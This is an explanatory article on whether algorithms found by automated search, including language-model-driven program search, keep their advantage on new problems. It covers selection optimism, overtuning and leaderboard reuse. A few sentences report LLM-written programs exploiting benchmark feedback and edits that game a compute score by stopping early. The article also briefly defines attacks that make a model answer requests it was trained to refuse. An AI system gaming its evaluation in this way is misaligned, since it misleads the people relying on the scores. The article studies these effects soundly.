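# Do algorithms found by automated search on one benchmark work elsewhere?

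## What it means for a found algorithm to transfer

In an automated search for algorithms, a computer proposes candidates, scores each one on a benchmark and keeps the best. Engineers have long used such searches to tune solvers and machine-learning models, and since 2023 researchers have also had language models write the candidates as program code. People usually want to use the best-scoring candidate on problems that weren't part of the search. The algorithm transfers if, on those problems, it keeps its advantage over the baseline, the older method it should replace.

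An instance is one concrete problem, such as a list of items to pack. Instances with shared structure form an instance class, such as all lists whose item sizes come from one distribution. The search benchmark is the set of instances, tasks or models on which the search optimizes an algorithm's score. A held-out test uses instances, tasks or models that the search did not use.

### The search loop

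*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (Lekavičius, Kömürcü and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop in nearly its simplest form. A language model edits the program that trains an image model to outline solar panels in aerial photographs. The edited program trains the image model for one hour, and an evaluator that the language model cannot edit scores the outlines on 256 validation images. Let c be the current program, Δ the edit and m the score. The loop keeps the edit if m(c + Δ) > m(c) and otherwise goes back to c. The language model then proposes another edit.

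Most loops need more conditions than that. In *Optimizing the Optimizer*, Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite a program that relaxes molecules by shifting their atoms step by step into a low-energy arrangement. The score was the number of times the program computed the forces on the atoms, which takes most of the computing time. A program that stopped early would score well, so the loop rejected any edit whose average drop in energy was smaller than the original program's. An edit that lowered the score on 469 training structures then had to lower it on 465 validation structures too. Because the loop used the validation structures to decide which edits to keep, they are part of the search benchmark and not a held-out test. Tsypin and colleagues set aside four more datasets for testing.

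The simplest kind of search tunes the settings of an existing program. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Glucose, a solver that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Glucose has 41 parameters. One of them sets how often the solver gives a variable a random value instead of following its own heuristic. At 1 the search is random, and at 0 it may get stuck. Formally, the tuner wants the setting θ with the lowest expected cost c(i, θ) over a distribution P of instances i. Because P is unknown, the tuner instead minimizes the average cost over a training set of collected instances, in the hope that the two minima are close together. Hyperparameter optimization, the tuning of machine-learning models, has the same structure, except that each instance is a whole dataset.

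Another kind of search trains a selector to choose among existing algorithms, and the selector is what has to transfer. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, describe the usual steps: compute numerical features of the instance, such as its number of variables and constraints, feed them to a trained model that predicts which algorithm in a portfolio will do best, and run that algorithm.

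The newest kind of automated search writes code. Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, date its start to 2023, when several groups in parallel put language models inside evolutionary loops. FunSearch is the best-known of those systems. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe its successor, AlphaEvolve, as having two parts. The generator is a language model that makes altered copies of the better programs in a population. The evaluator is fixed code that runs each copy and gives it a numerical score. Unlike tuning, this kind of search doesn't need a list of permitted settings drawn up beforehand.

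Georgiev and colleagues run AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, a program has to find one good object, such as a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no short cycles. Nobody needs the program once the graph is found, so the question of transfer doesn't arise. It does arise in generalizer mode, where the program must solve the problem for any size n but the evaluator can test only some values of n.

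### A packing rule that wins and loses

Online bin packing is simple enough to work through by hand, and searches with language models have used it as a test case since FunSearch. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a problem in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must immediately and permanently assign each to a bin. All bins have the same capacity, the supply is unlimited, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The standard rule, Best Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it and opens a new bin only if none does.

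Suppose each bin holds 10 and every item is a 6 or a 4. A search proposes a version of Best Fit that never puts two 4s together, and scores it on the sequence 4, 4, 6, 6. Ordinary Best Fit puts both 4s in one bin, which leaves room for only 2 more, so each 6 needs its own bin and the total is three. The amended rule puts each 4 in its own bin, and the 6s then fill both bins exactly. The search keeps the amended rule because it uses two bins instead of three, and no packing could use fewer.

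If the stream instead contains only 4s, Best Fit packs two to a bin. The amended rule opens a bin for every item, so it uses twice as many bins.

*Green Bin Packing* (2025) calls algorithms AnyFit if they never open a new bin while the current item fits into an open one. Best Fit is an AnyFit algorithm, and all such algorithms need three bins for 4, 4, 6, 6 because the second 4 has to go in the same bin as the first. The amended rule is not AnyFit. It went wrong because it leaves space for 6s that may not arrive, and the benchmark contained only a sequence in which they did.

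### Kinds of transfer

The same rule can be put through harder and harder tests, roughly in the order below.

The first kind of transfer is to new instances of the same class. Take the class of all lists with equally many 6s and 4s, in any order. Under the amended rule, whenever a 4 or a 6 arrives and a lone item of the other size is waiting in a bin, the new item joins it, so every bin ends up with one of each. This is optimal because two 6s cannot share a bin. The rule therefore beats or ties Best Fit on every list in the class, including those not used in the search. Such proofs are rare. Researchers normally test the algorithm on fresh instances drawn from the class. Even this mild test can reveal overtuning, in which a search ends on a setting that performs worse across the class than one it had selected earlier.

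The amended rule loses its advantage on some other instance classes. When there are at least twice as many 4s as 6s, Best Fit never needs more bins than the amended rule, whatever the order. With 7s and 3s, the amendment never applies, so the two rules pack identically. An advantage can thus become a loss or disappear, and a test that checks only whether the new rule still wins would not distinguish between these outcomes.

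Whether an algorithm's advantage carries over to larger problems depends on how the problem grows. If the sequence 4, 4, 6, 6 is repeated ten times, Best Fit needs only one more bin than the amended rule, 21 against 20, because it can put the 4s of each round in with the 6s of the round before. The saving stays at one bin however many times the sequence repeats. If the sequence is instead twenty 4s followed by twenty 6s, Best Fit needs 30 bins and the amended rule needs 20, so the rule still saves a third.

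A further test is to run the algorithm on a different task or model. Many algorithms can't be tested this way, because a packing rule, for example, can't be applied to route planning. The test suits procedures that work with many tasks or models, such as a method for training neural networks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, give the example of an agent that designs a loss function, the quantity a network is trained to minimize. The agent tries its designs on two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the finished loss function is then used to train a new classifier on a third, CIFAR-100. Goldie and colleagues criticize many existing benchmarks for skipping this last step. Those benchmarks train a model with the new algorithm and score that model on unseen images from the same collection the agent worked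 with, which tests the model on new data but doesn't test the algorithm on a new problem.

Finally, suppose an opponent who has read the amended rule chooses the items to make it fail. This opponent will send only 4s, which already pushes the rule to twice the optimal number of bins. By contrast, Nikoleit and colleagues cite a proof that Best Fit never uses more than 1.7 times the optimal number on any sequence. *Green Bin Packing* quotes a bound showing that no online rule can guarantee staying below 248/161 (about 1.54) times the optimal number against such an opponent.

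The same situation arises with AI models. An attack is an input, or a procedure for producing inputs, that makes a model misbehave, for instance by answering a request its developer trained it to refuse. A defence is a change to the model or the system around it meant to prevent this.

If we averaged all these tests into one transfer rate for the packing rule, the result would mostly reflect who chose the tests. The rule has a perfect record on balanced lists and a terrible one on streams of 4s, so mixing the two could give any figure in between. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents that learn by trial and error, generalisation is a class of problems, and getting better at some of them could make an agent worse at others. The "no free lunch" theorems, which van Stein and colleagues invoke for optimization,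 underlie this point. They show that, with no assumptions about which problems will turn up, no optimization algorithm beats any other overall. An algorithm can have an advantage only on a restricted class of problems with some structure to exploit.

Results at several distances from the original problem give a more accurate picture of transfer than a single rate. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) reports such results for methods of training language models on programming problems, using five levels of test. The first asks for exact recall. The second changes the format of the solution, and the third also changes the story around the problem. The fourth keeps only the broad family of problem, and the fifth has no deliberate link to the original. The result is a curve of pass rates against distance. For found algorithms, even ranking tests by distance is imprecise. The packing rule, for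 example, still works when its pattern is stretched tenfold but fails on a short list of 4s.

### Measuring transfer

The most direct measure is the share of gain retained, which is the improvement over the baseline on the held-out test divided by the improvement on the search benchmark. On the list 4, 4, 6, 6, the amended rule saves one bin in three. On the tenfold repetition it saves one in 21, so it retains a seventh of its gain. The improvement measured on the search benchmark may be unreliable because, as *ParamILS* (2014) notes for tuning, the instances used to pick the winner give a biased estimate of how good it is.

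Kirk and colleagues discuss a related measure, the generalisation gap, which is the average test error minus the average training error. The gap can be zero even for a model that guesses at random in both training and testing, and an easier test set can hide a real loss in performance.

Headroom closed is the share of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score that the new method removes. On the tenfold repetition, the amended rule uses 20 bins, which is the optimum, so it closes all of the headroom. It retains only a seventh of its gain because the baseline left very little room for improvement.

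Perfect scores are often unknown, but research on algorithm selection has a substitute. Lindauer and colleagues place a selector on a scale between the single best solver, the one algorithm that does best over all the training instances, and the virtual best solver, an imaginary selector that always picks the right algorithm and spends no time choosing. Their formula is (selector − virtual best) / (single best − virtual best), where each term is a score for which lower is better. A perfect selector gets 0 and one that only matches the single best solver gets 1, so headroom closed is 1 minus the result. Headroom closed can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few very bad cases can weigh too heavily in an average, as *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) warns.

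The third common measure is rank, which is found by ordering the competing algorithms on each instance, then averaging their positions or counting their wins. Rank can be used when scores are on different scales, but it ignores the size of a win. For example, a test set might contain five instances of the sequence 4, 4, 6, 6 and one stream of twenty 4s. Across all six instances, Best Fit uses 25 bins, the amended rule uses 30, and a perfect packing uses 20.

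| Measure | Amended rule against Best Fit |
|---|---|
| Instances won | 5 of 6 |
| Bins relative to Best Fit, averaged over instances | 0.89 |
| Total bins relative to Best Fit | 1.20 |
| Headroom closed, on totals | −100% |

On the same packings, the new rule is better by the first two rows and worse by the last two. Tsypin and colleagues therefore report both a pooled and a per-molecule compute ratio. The pooled ratio mostly reflects the molecules that take longest, while the per-molecule ratio counts each molecule equally.

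The choice of baseline can change the answer just as much. Compared with a method that opens a new bin for every item, the amended rule would halve the number of bins on 4, 4, 6, 6 and tie on the stream of 4s, so it would look like a harmless improvement. Only the comparison with Best Fit shows that the rule doubles the number of bins on the stream of 4s. Tsypin and colleagues guarded against a weak baseline by measuring 27 configurations of existing optimizers and choosing the one that needed the fewest force calculations.

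Ranks also have a baseline problem, because an algorithm's rank depends on which others it is compared with. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe a researcher who enters a new algorithm along with several weaker variants of it. Suppose there are four variants, and the new algorithm and the old one each win on half the datasets. The new algorithm comes second where the old one wins, but the old one comes sixth where the new one wins, because the four variants also beat it there. The new algorithm's average rank is then 1.5 and the old one's is 3.5, whereas both would average 1.5 without the variants.

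## Why the winner of a search looks better than it is

Suppose a search scores 100 candidates with the same true quality, meaning the same average score over the whole instance class. Their benchmark scores will still differ, because each is an average over a limited number of instances, and some candidates happen to suit those instances. The search keeps the highest scorer, which in this case is just the luckiest. Selection optimism is how much a winner's benchmark score overstates its true quality because the search picked it for that score.

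### The best of many noisy scores

Let each score be the candidate's true quality plus noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that one candidate's noise exceeds x is at most e^(−x²/2σ²), so among k equally good candidates, the expected number whose noise exceeds x is at most k times that. This bound falls to 1 at x = σ√(2 ln k), so the luckiest candidate's noise should be near that value. The formula overestimates when k is small. For 100 candidates it gives 3.0σ, while the exact average is 2.5σ.

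The noise in an average score shrinks as the benchmark grows. If scores on single instances have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 25 instances has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the winner of 100 candidates looks about 5 points better than it is. With 400 instances, the standard deviation of the average falls to half a point, and the winner looks about 1.25 points better than it is.

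| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the winner | With 25 instances | With 400 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 5.0 points | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 6.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 7.7 points | 1.9 points |

Trying 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the excess in the winner's score by only about half, while testing each one on 16 times as many instances cuts it to a quarter.

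Real candidates differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose their true qualities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ. On average, a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is noise. If σ and τ are both 2 points, the winner of 100 scores about 7 points above the average candidate, and about 3.5 of those points are real. If the baseline is as good as the average candidate, the winner would keep half its gain on fresh instances. The top scorer is still the best choice in this situation, even though its score overstates its true quality.

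These figures also assume that the noise in each candidate's score is independent. Two programs that differ in one line will mostly do well and badly on the same instances, so the winner's score is inflated less when it is picked from 100 near-copies than from 100 unrelated programs.

### How many instances a tuner needs

An average excess doesn't limit how wrong one particular search can be. Learning theory has a tool for that called uniform convergence: a bound on the gap between measured and true quality that holds for all candidates at once, and therefore for whichever one the search picks. Take scores between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one candidate's average over K instances is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Kε²). For m candidates, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most m times as large. Setting this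 total to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2K).

For 100 candidates, 400 instances and 95% confidence, ε is about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while the average excess is 1.25 points. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold even for the noisiest scores possible on that scale. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound that uses the actual variance. In the same example, that bound is about 3 points.

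Their formula splits the variance into two parts. One comes from differences between instances and shrinks only as the number of instances grows. The other comes from the solver's random choices and shrinks as the total number of runs grows. Repeating runs of a setting on the same few instances therefore can't replace adding more instances. Liu and colleagues also prove that a tuner with a fixed number of runs should always spread them as evenly as possible over its instances.

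To test the theory, they used four tuning problems involving solvers for logic puzzles and route planning. For each problem, they ran 500 settings five times on every instance, then randomly split the instances into training and test sets 2,500 times. The largest error among m settings rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as a function of ln m does. The error of the best-scoring setting followed a similar curve. Because they fitted the curve's two constants to the data, the experiment supports only the shape of the bound, not its size.

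Both bounds require a finite number of settings, but a parameter that can take any value between 0 and 1 has infinitely many. Liu and colleagues get around this by assuming that similar settings perform similarly, which they call a mild assumption. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) had already explained why this assumption can fail. One rule for filling a knapsack takes items of value v and size s in decreasing order of v/s^ρ, as long as they fit. At ρ = 0 it starts with the most valuable items, and at ρ = 1 with those that have the most value for their size. A tiny change in ρ can swap two items in the order and change everything the rule packs afterwards.

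Gupta and Roughgarden count distinct behaviours instead of settings. As ρ rises, any two items swap places at most once. A set of s instances with n items each has at most (sn)² pairs to compare, so the swaps divide the range of ρ into at most (sn)² + 1 intervals. All settings within an interval give the same packing on every instance. On 50 instances of 100 items, the infinitely many settings therefore produce at most about 25 million distinct behaviours, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of behaviours.

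The formal version uses the pseudo-dimension d of a family of algorithms. This is the largest number of instances that can each be given a threshold so that the family produces every possible pattern of scores above and below the thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of order (H/ε)²(d + ln(1/δ)) instances is enough to estimate every algorithm's average score to within ε, where H is the range of the scores. For a finite set of algorithms, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. For one-parameter greedy rules like the knapsack rule, d is of order log n, where n is the number of items in an instance.

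Balcan, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, extended the method well beyond greedy rules. They fix one instance and treat performance as a function of the parameters. For many kinds of algorithm, from integer-programming solvers to programs that align DNA sequences, this function has jumps but is made up of simple pieces, such as flat steps. The bound depends on how complex the pieces and their boundaries are, and only logarithmically on the number of boundaries. It holds however a person or program chose the setting.

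The number of pieces can still be huge for CPLEX, a widely used commercial solver for integer programs (optimization problems with whole-number variables). Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration*, replace the true function with a simpler one that has few pieces and stays close to it at every setting. In their CPLEX experiments, the same guarantee then needed up to 700 times fewer training instances. Closeness on average isn't enough, because a search might settle on the rare settings where the approximation is bad. They construct a case in which average closeness gives no useful guarantee.

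### Larger portfolios can do worse

An algorithm selector can overfit in more ways than a single setting can, because the training instances determine both the portfolio and the rule for choosing from it. *Generalization in Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selection* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik) proves that the resulting error is at most on the order of √((d + κ ln t)/N), ignoring some logarithmic factors. Here κ is the number of settings in the portfolio, N is the number of training instances, t is the number of pieces in the performance function, and d measures the selector's complexity. The paper also proves that a large portfolio can overfit even if the selector is extremely simple.

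Their experiment tuned one CPLEX parameter, which affects how the solver divides a problem into smaller ones, on simulated auctions. A greedy procedure added settings to a portfolio one by one. For each setting, they trained a model to predict the size of the solver's search tree from 140 features of the auction, and the selector picked the setting with the smallest predicted tree. With 200,000 training instances, results on fresh auctions kept improving up to ten settings, although the gap between training and test results widened. With 100 or 1,000 training instances and portfolios of up to 20 settings, results on fresh auctions improved up to a point and then got worse. A perfect selector would never do worse with an extra setting to choose from, so the decline came from the selector's mistakes.

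### When each score shapes the next proposal

When the candidates are programs, it is impractical to let m count everything a search could return. There are 2^8000 possible strings of 1,000 eight-bit characters, and with that many candidates the Hoeffding bound requires about 277,000 instances to guarantee every score to within 10 points. An actual search might try a few hundred programs. If someone had listed those programs in advance, m would count only them, and a few hundred instances would be enough. But a search chooses each program in response to earlier scores, so the list depends on the instances used to test it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* and name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example.

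Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to exploit a contest's scores. In a contest with yes-or-no questions, an entrant submits k random lists of answers, discards those that score worse than chance, and submits the majority vote of the rest. Each remaining list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 400 random lists, the best single list would score about 52% and the vote about 57%. On any other questions, the vote would be right half the time. With n questions, the vote's excess over chance grows like √(k/n), far faster than the √((ln k)/n) from picking the best list.

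One way to limit the damage is to count the information that the scores give away. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, then at most 2^k different histories are possible, and each leads to one next proposal. A uniform bound over all the proposals in this tree of possibilities covers whatever the search ends up doing. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies this argument of Dwork and colleagues to loops in which a language model writes programs. With probability at least 1 − β, no program's score exceeds its true quality by more than

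r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N),

where B is the range of the scores and N the number of instances. The excess is thus at most of order √(k/N). Gallego also proves that no guarantee can improve on this rate if programs can recognize which instance they are running on.

A loop that keeps or rejects each proposal leaks at least one bit of information about the test configurations per step. Gallego calculates the error bound r, at 95% confidence, for a ten-step search scored on three test configurations. Even at one bit per step, r is 1.33 times the range of the scores, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The loop in Gallego's experiments returned full numerical scores, which can leak up to 1,920 bits in ten steps, and the same reduction would then take about 67,000 configurations. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that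 the scores are inflated, but some programs in those experiments did exploit the feedback.

Giving entrants less feedback about their test scores reduces this bias. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a scoring rule for contests, announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Because scores have a limited range, only a limited number of such improvements can occur, so the entire history of announced scores has a short description. After k submissions scored on n test examples, the leaderboard's error is therefore at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses the submissions. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on held-out data. If the two agree, the analyst gets only a confirmation. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise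 added.

### Why heavy reuse has often done little harm

Public leaderboards have been much more reliable than the theory suggests, even though thousands of people tune their entries against the same test data for months. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during the contest and uses the other part only for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had found the same in a contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private one, a difference small enough to be chance.

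Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They used the same image sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

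Three things could cause such a fall: chance in drawing the new images, models adapted to the old images, or a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Recht and colleagues rule out chance because 10,000 new ImageNet images leave a margin of error of only about one point. If adaptation were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, since they followed more years of tuning on the same images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The order of the models barely changed. Among the ImageNet models designed by automated search, PNASNet moved from first to third and NASNet from fourth to first. Recht and colleagues also got almost the original ImageNet accuracies when they used only the easiest of their new images, which suggests that the difference in difficulty caused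 the fall.

The slopes are weaker evidence than the rankings, because changing the scale changes the slopes but not the order of the models. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the weakest models fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The weaker model lost many more percentage points, but the best model's error rate nearly tripled while the weaker model's less than doubled.

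The size of the test sets is part of the explanation. For a model that is right 80% of the time, chance moves the score on 10,000 images by about 0.4 points, and the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would gain only 1.3. The ImageNet models in the study ranged from 21% to 83%, so luck had little influence on the order. Entries also resemble one another. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 scores rose and fell together when they split the data differently, probably because related models failed on the same photos. They also suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule, and so learn little about the test data. The majority-vote trick works only for someone who sets out to exploit the scores.

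More recent studies give a more mixed picture. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel over a contest, but with considerable variance, and that they differ widely in some contests. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, found that entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, and therefore ranked its agents against the private one. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for ranking search results, the entry that led on 5,793 public queries could expect only third or fourth place on 45 private ones. Selection optimism predicts such a drop, but with only 45 queries, chance could also have reshuffled entries of similar quality.

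Small test sets are the most worrying case. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each had a 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 69% by luck alone. Real entries are neither independent nor equally good, so luck probably inflates the top score by less, but on 100 tasks the inflation could still exceed the gap between the leading systems.

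Automated searches often lack the protections that kept ImageNet's rankings stable. Their benchmarks can be tiny, like Gallego's three configurations. The solar-panel loop keeps any edit that raises the score, however slightly, whereas the Ladder would require a minimum improvement. Some searches do guard against luck. Tsypin and colleagues' search for a molecule-relaxing program accepted an edit only if it also helped on a second set of structures. A worthless edit that moves the score up or down at random passes one such check half the time, and two independent checks a quarter of the time.

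### Test instances from another source

All of these bounds, from Hoeffding's to Gallego's, assume that future instances come from the same distribution as the benchmark instances. They don't limit the loss when the distribution changes, and that loss can be much larger than selection optimism. On ImageNet, years of reuse did little visible damage, but when researchers carefully tried to collect the same kind of images again, even the best models scored more than 10 points lower on the new set. In the bin-packing example, scoring the amended rule on another million balanced lists of 6s and 4s would shrink all of these bounds to almost nothing, but the rule would still fail on a stream of 4s.

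## How often tuned settings fail on fresh data of the same kind

Overtuning, in which a search replaces a better earlier setting with a worse one, happens only when noise in the scores ranks the two in the wrong order, so selection optimism alone doesn't cause it.

Hyperparameter tuning provides the best evidence on how often tuned settings fail on fresh data. Several groups have published complete tuning runs that include each setting's score during the search and on data the search never used. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) re-analysed the runs from seven such studies.

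### Defining overtuning

For each setting λ, a tuner trains a model on one part of a dataset and measures its error on another part, the validation data. Call this error val(λ). The error on new data from the same source is test(λ), which researchers estimate on a third part that the tuner never sees. In this invented run, a tuner tries four settings:

| Setting | Validation error | Test error | Lowest validation error so far? |
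|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | yes |
| 2 | 17% | 18% | yes |
| 3 | 18% | 16% | no |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | yes |

The tuner returns setting 4. Let λ₁ be the first setting, λ* the final choice, T the set of all settings tried, and B the set of those that were the best so far at some point (here 1, 2 and 4). Schneider and colleagues' measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | In this run |
|---|---|---|
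| Overtuning | test(λ*) − min over B of test(λ) | 20 − 18 = 2 points |
| Relative overtuning | overtuning / (test(λ₁) − min over B of test(λ)) | 2 / (22 − 18) = 0.5 |
| Meta-overfitting | test(λ*) − val(λ*) | 20 − 15 = 5 points |
| Test regret | test(λ*) − min over T of test(λ) | 20 − 16 = 4 points |

With setting 2, the tuner had cut the test error by 4 points, but it then lost half of that gain. A relative overtuning of 1 means that the whole gain was lost, and anything higher means that the search ended worse than it began. If setting 4 had a test error of 23%, the relative overtuning would be 5/4, or 1.25. Setting 3 has the lowest test error, but it affects only the test regret because it was never the tuner's best so far.

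Meta-overfitting does no harm by itself. If every validation error were 5 points too low, the tuner would still pick the right setting. Overtuning is not a good measure for comparing tuners. Schneider and colleagues imagine one tuner that tries a single setting and ends with a test error of 35%, and another that reaches 20% but ends at 22%. Only the second has overtuned, but its final error is 13 points lower.

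### What the seven studies show

The seven studies tuned many kinds of model, from linear models to large neural networks. All the runs in the main analysis tried settings at random or from a fixed grid. About 60% of them had no overtuning. In 70%, relative overtuning was below 0.1, so the tuner kept more than nine-tenths of the best gain it had reached. In about 10%, it was above 1, so the final choice was worse on new data than the first setting.

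These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point if the score is accuracy), because dividing by such a small gain would give enormous or undefined values. Of all runs, about 43% made a larger gain and kept more than nine-tenths of it, while about 6% made one and then ended worse than they began. The total share that ended worse could be higher than 6%, since some of the omitted runs may also have ended slightly worse than they began.

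The pooled figures also obscure large differences between studies, because some studies contributed many more runs than others. FCNet, which tuned neural networks on four datasets, had almost no overtuning even though it tried 62,208 settings on each. In TabRepo, a collection of results on 175 datasets with roughly 200 settings per kind of model, more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began. The number of settings tried is therefore a poor guide to the risk of overtuning. The noise in each score matters more, which is consistent with the arithmetic in the previous section.

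### What makes overtuning more likely

One of the seven studies, by Nagler and colleagues (2024), varied the conditions systematically. They tuned four kinds of model on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, using 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows and three different metrics. They also compared several ways of splitting the data. The simplest, holdout, splits the data once, into 80% training and 20% validation data. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the data serves once as validation data, and the tuner averages the five scores. The most thorough method repeats five-fold cross-validation five times with different splits.

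Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 of these runs, each of which tried 500 random settings. Its coefficients translate into the following changes in the odds of any overtuning:

| Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, instead of holdout | 0.62 |
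| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |

The kind of model being tuned made the largest difference to overtuning. Elastic net is a linear model, while CatBoost combines many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns. The statistical analysis simplifies by treating each factor's effect as the same in all conditions. In the raw results, CatBoost overtuned heavily with holdout, but repeated cross-validation removed most of the overtuning.

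Overtuning was less common with accuracy than with ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, or log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. When it did occur with accuracy, however, it erased a larger share of the gain. Overtuning may be less common with accuracy because accuracy on 100 validation rows can change only in steps of a whole percentage point. The best-so-far setting then changes less often, so the search has fewer chances to switch to a worse one.

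The search method also had mixed effects. Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Two Bayesian optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but the overtuning was milder when it happened. HEBO also had lower test regret, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that it tends to find settings that generalize better. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that test regret depends on which settings each tuner tried, which makes the comparison shaky.

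### Does a longer search make it worse?

Fabris and Freitas (2019), in *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, expected validation scores to become more misleading the more often a tuner reused its validation data. They ran auto-sklearn, which chooses and tunes models automatically, once on each of 17 datasets for 30 hours. It completed between 8 and 428 iterations, but the number of iterations did not correlate significantly with the gap between validation and test scores (r = 0.31, p = 0.23).

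This is only weak evidence that longer searches are harmless. With 17 datasets, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. The datasets also differed in size and difficulty, which could hide an effect of search length. On three of them, the test score fell during the search while the validation score rose.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, instead compared early and late iterations on the same dataset. They ran random search and Bayesian optimization for 250 iterations each, 100 times on each of 64 datasets. For each iteration, they averaged the gap between validation and test scores for the setting the tuner proposed, whether or not it became the best so far. This separates the tuner's adaptation to the validation data from the optimism that comes from picking the setting with the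 best validation score. Random search proposes settings without using earlier scores, so its average gap should stay near zero.

Under Bayesian optimization, the gap grew significantly over the search on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number instead of a category. On a classification dataset called adult, settings proposed near the end looked more accurate than they were, by about 0.8 percentage points with holdout and 0.5 points with ten-fold cross-validation. Larger validation sets helped random search more than Bayesian optimization. The score of Bayesian optimization's final choice was 1.1 times as inflated as random search's with 100 validation rows, and 3.3 times as inflated with 5,000.

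Schröder and colleagues' design is much better suited to the question, but they measured inflated scores, not overtuning. Bayesian optimization still found better settings than random search. On the adult dataset, test accuracy levelled off while validation accuracy kept rising, so the extra iterations didn't help but did little harm. Schneider and colleagues found similar results for random search. In their fitted model, the odds of overtuning roughly double over 500 settings, but nearly all of the increase comes in the first half. These results suggest that a longer search makes the selected settings' score less reliable but usually doesn't make the settings themselves much worse.

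It can be hard to tell how many options people really tried in a search. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods of filling in missing values, and keep whichever works best. Many don't realize that this is also tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it when they evaluate the model.

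### Remedies

More data and repeated cross-validation both reduced overtuning in Schneider and colleagues' analysis. But extra data is often unavailable, and repeating five-fold cross-validation five times means training 25 models per setting instead of one.

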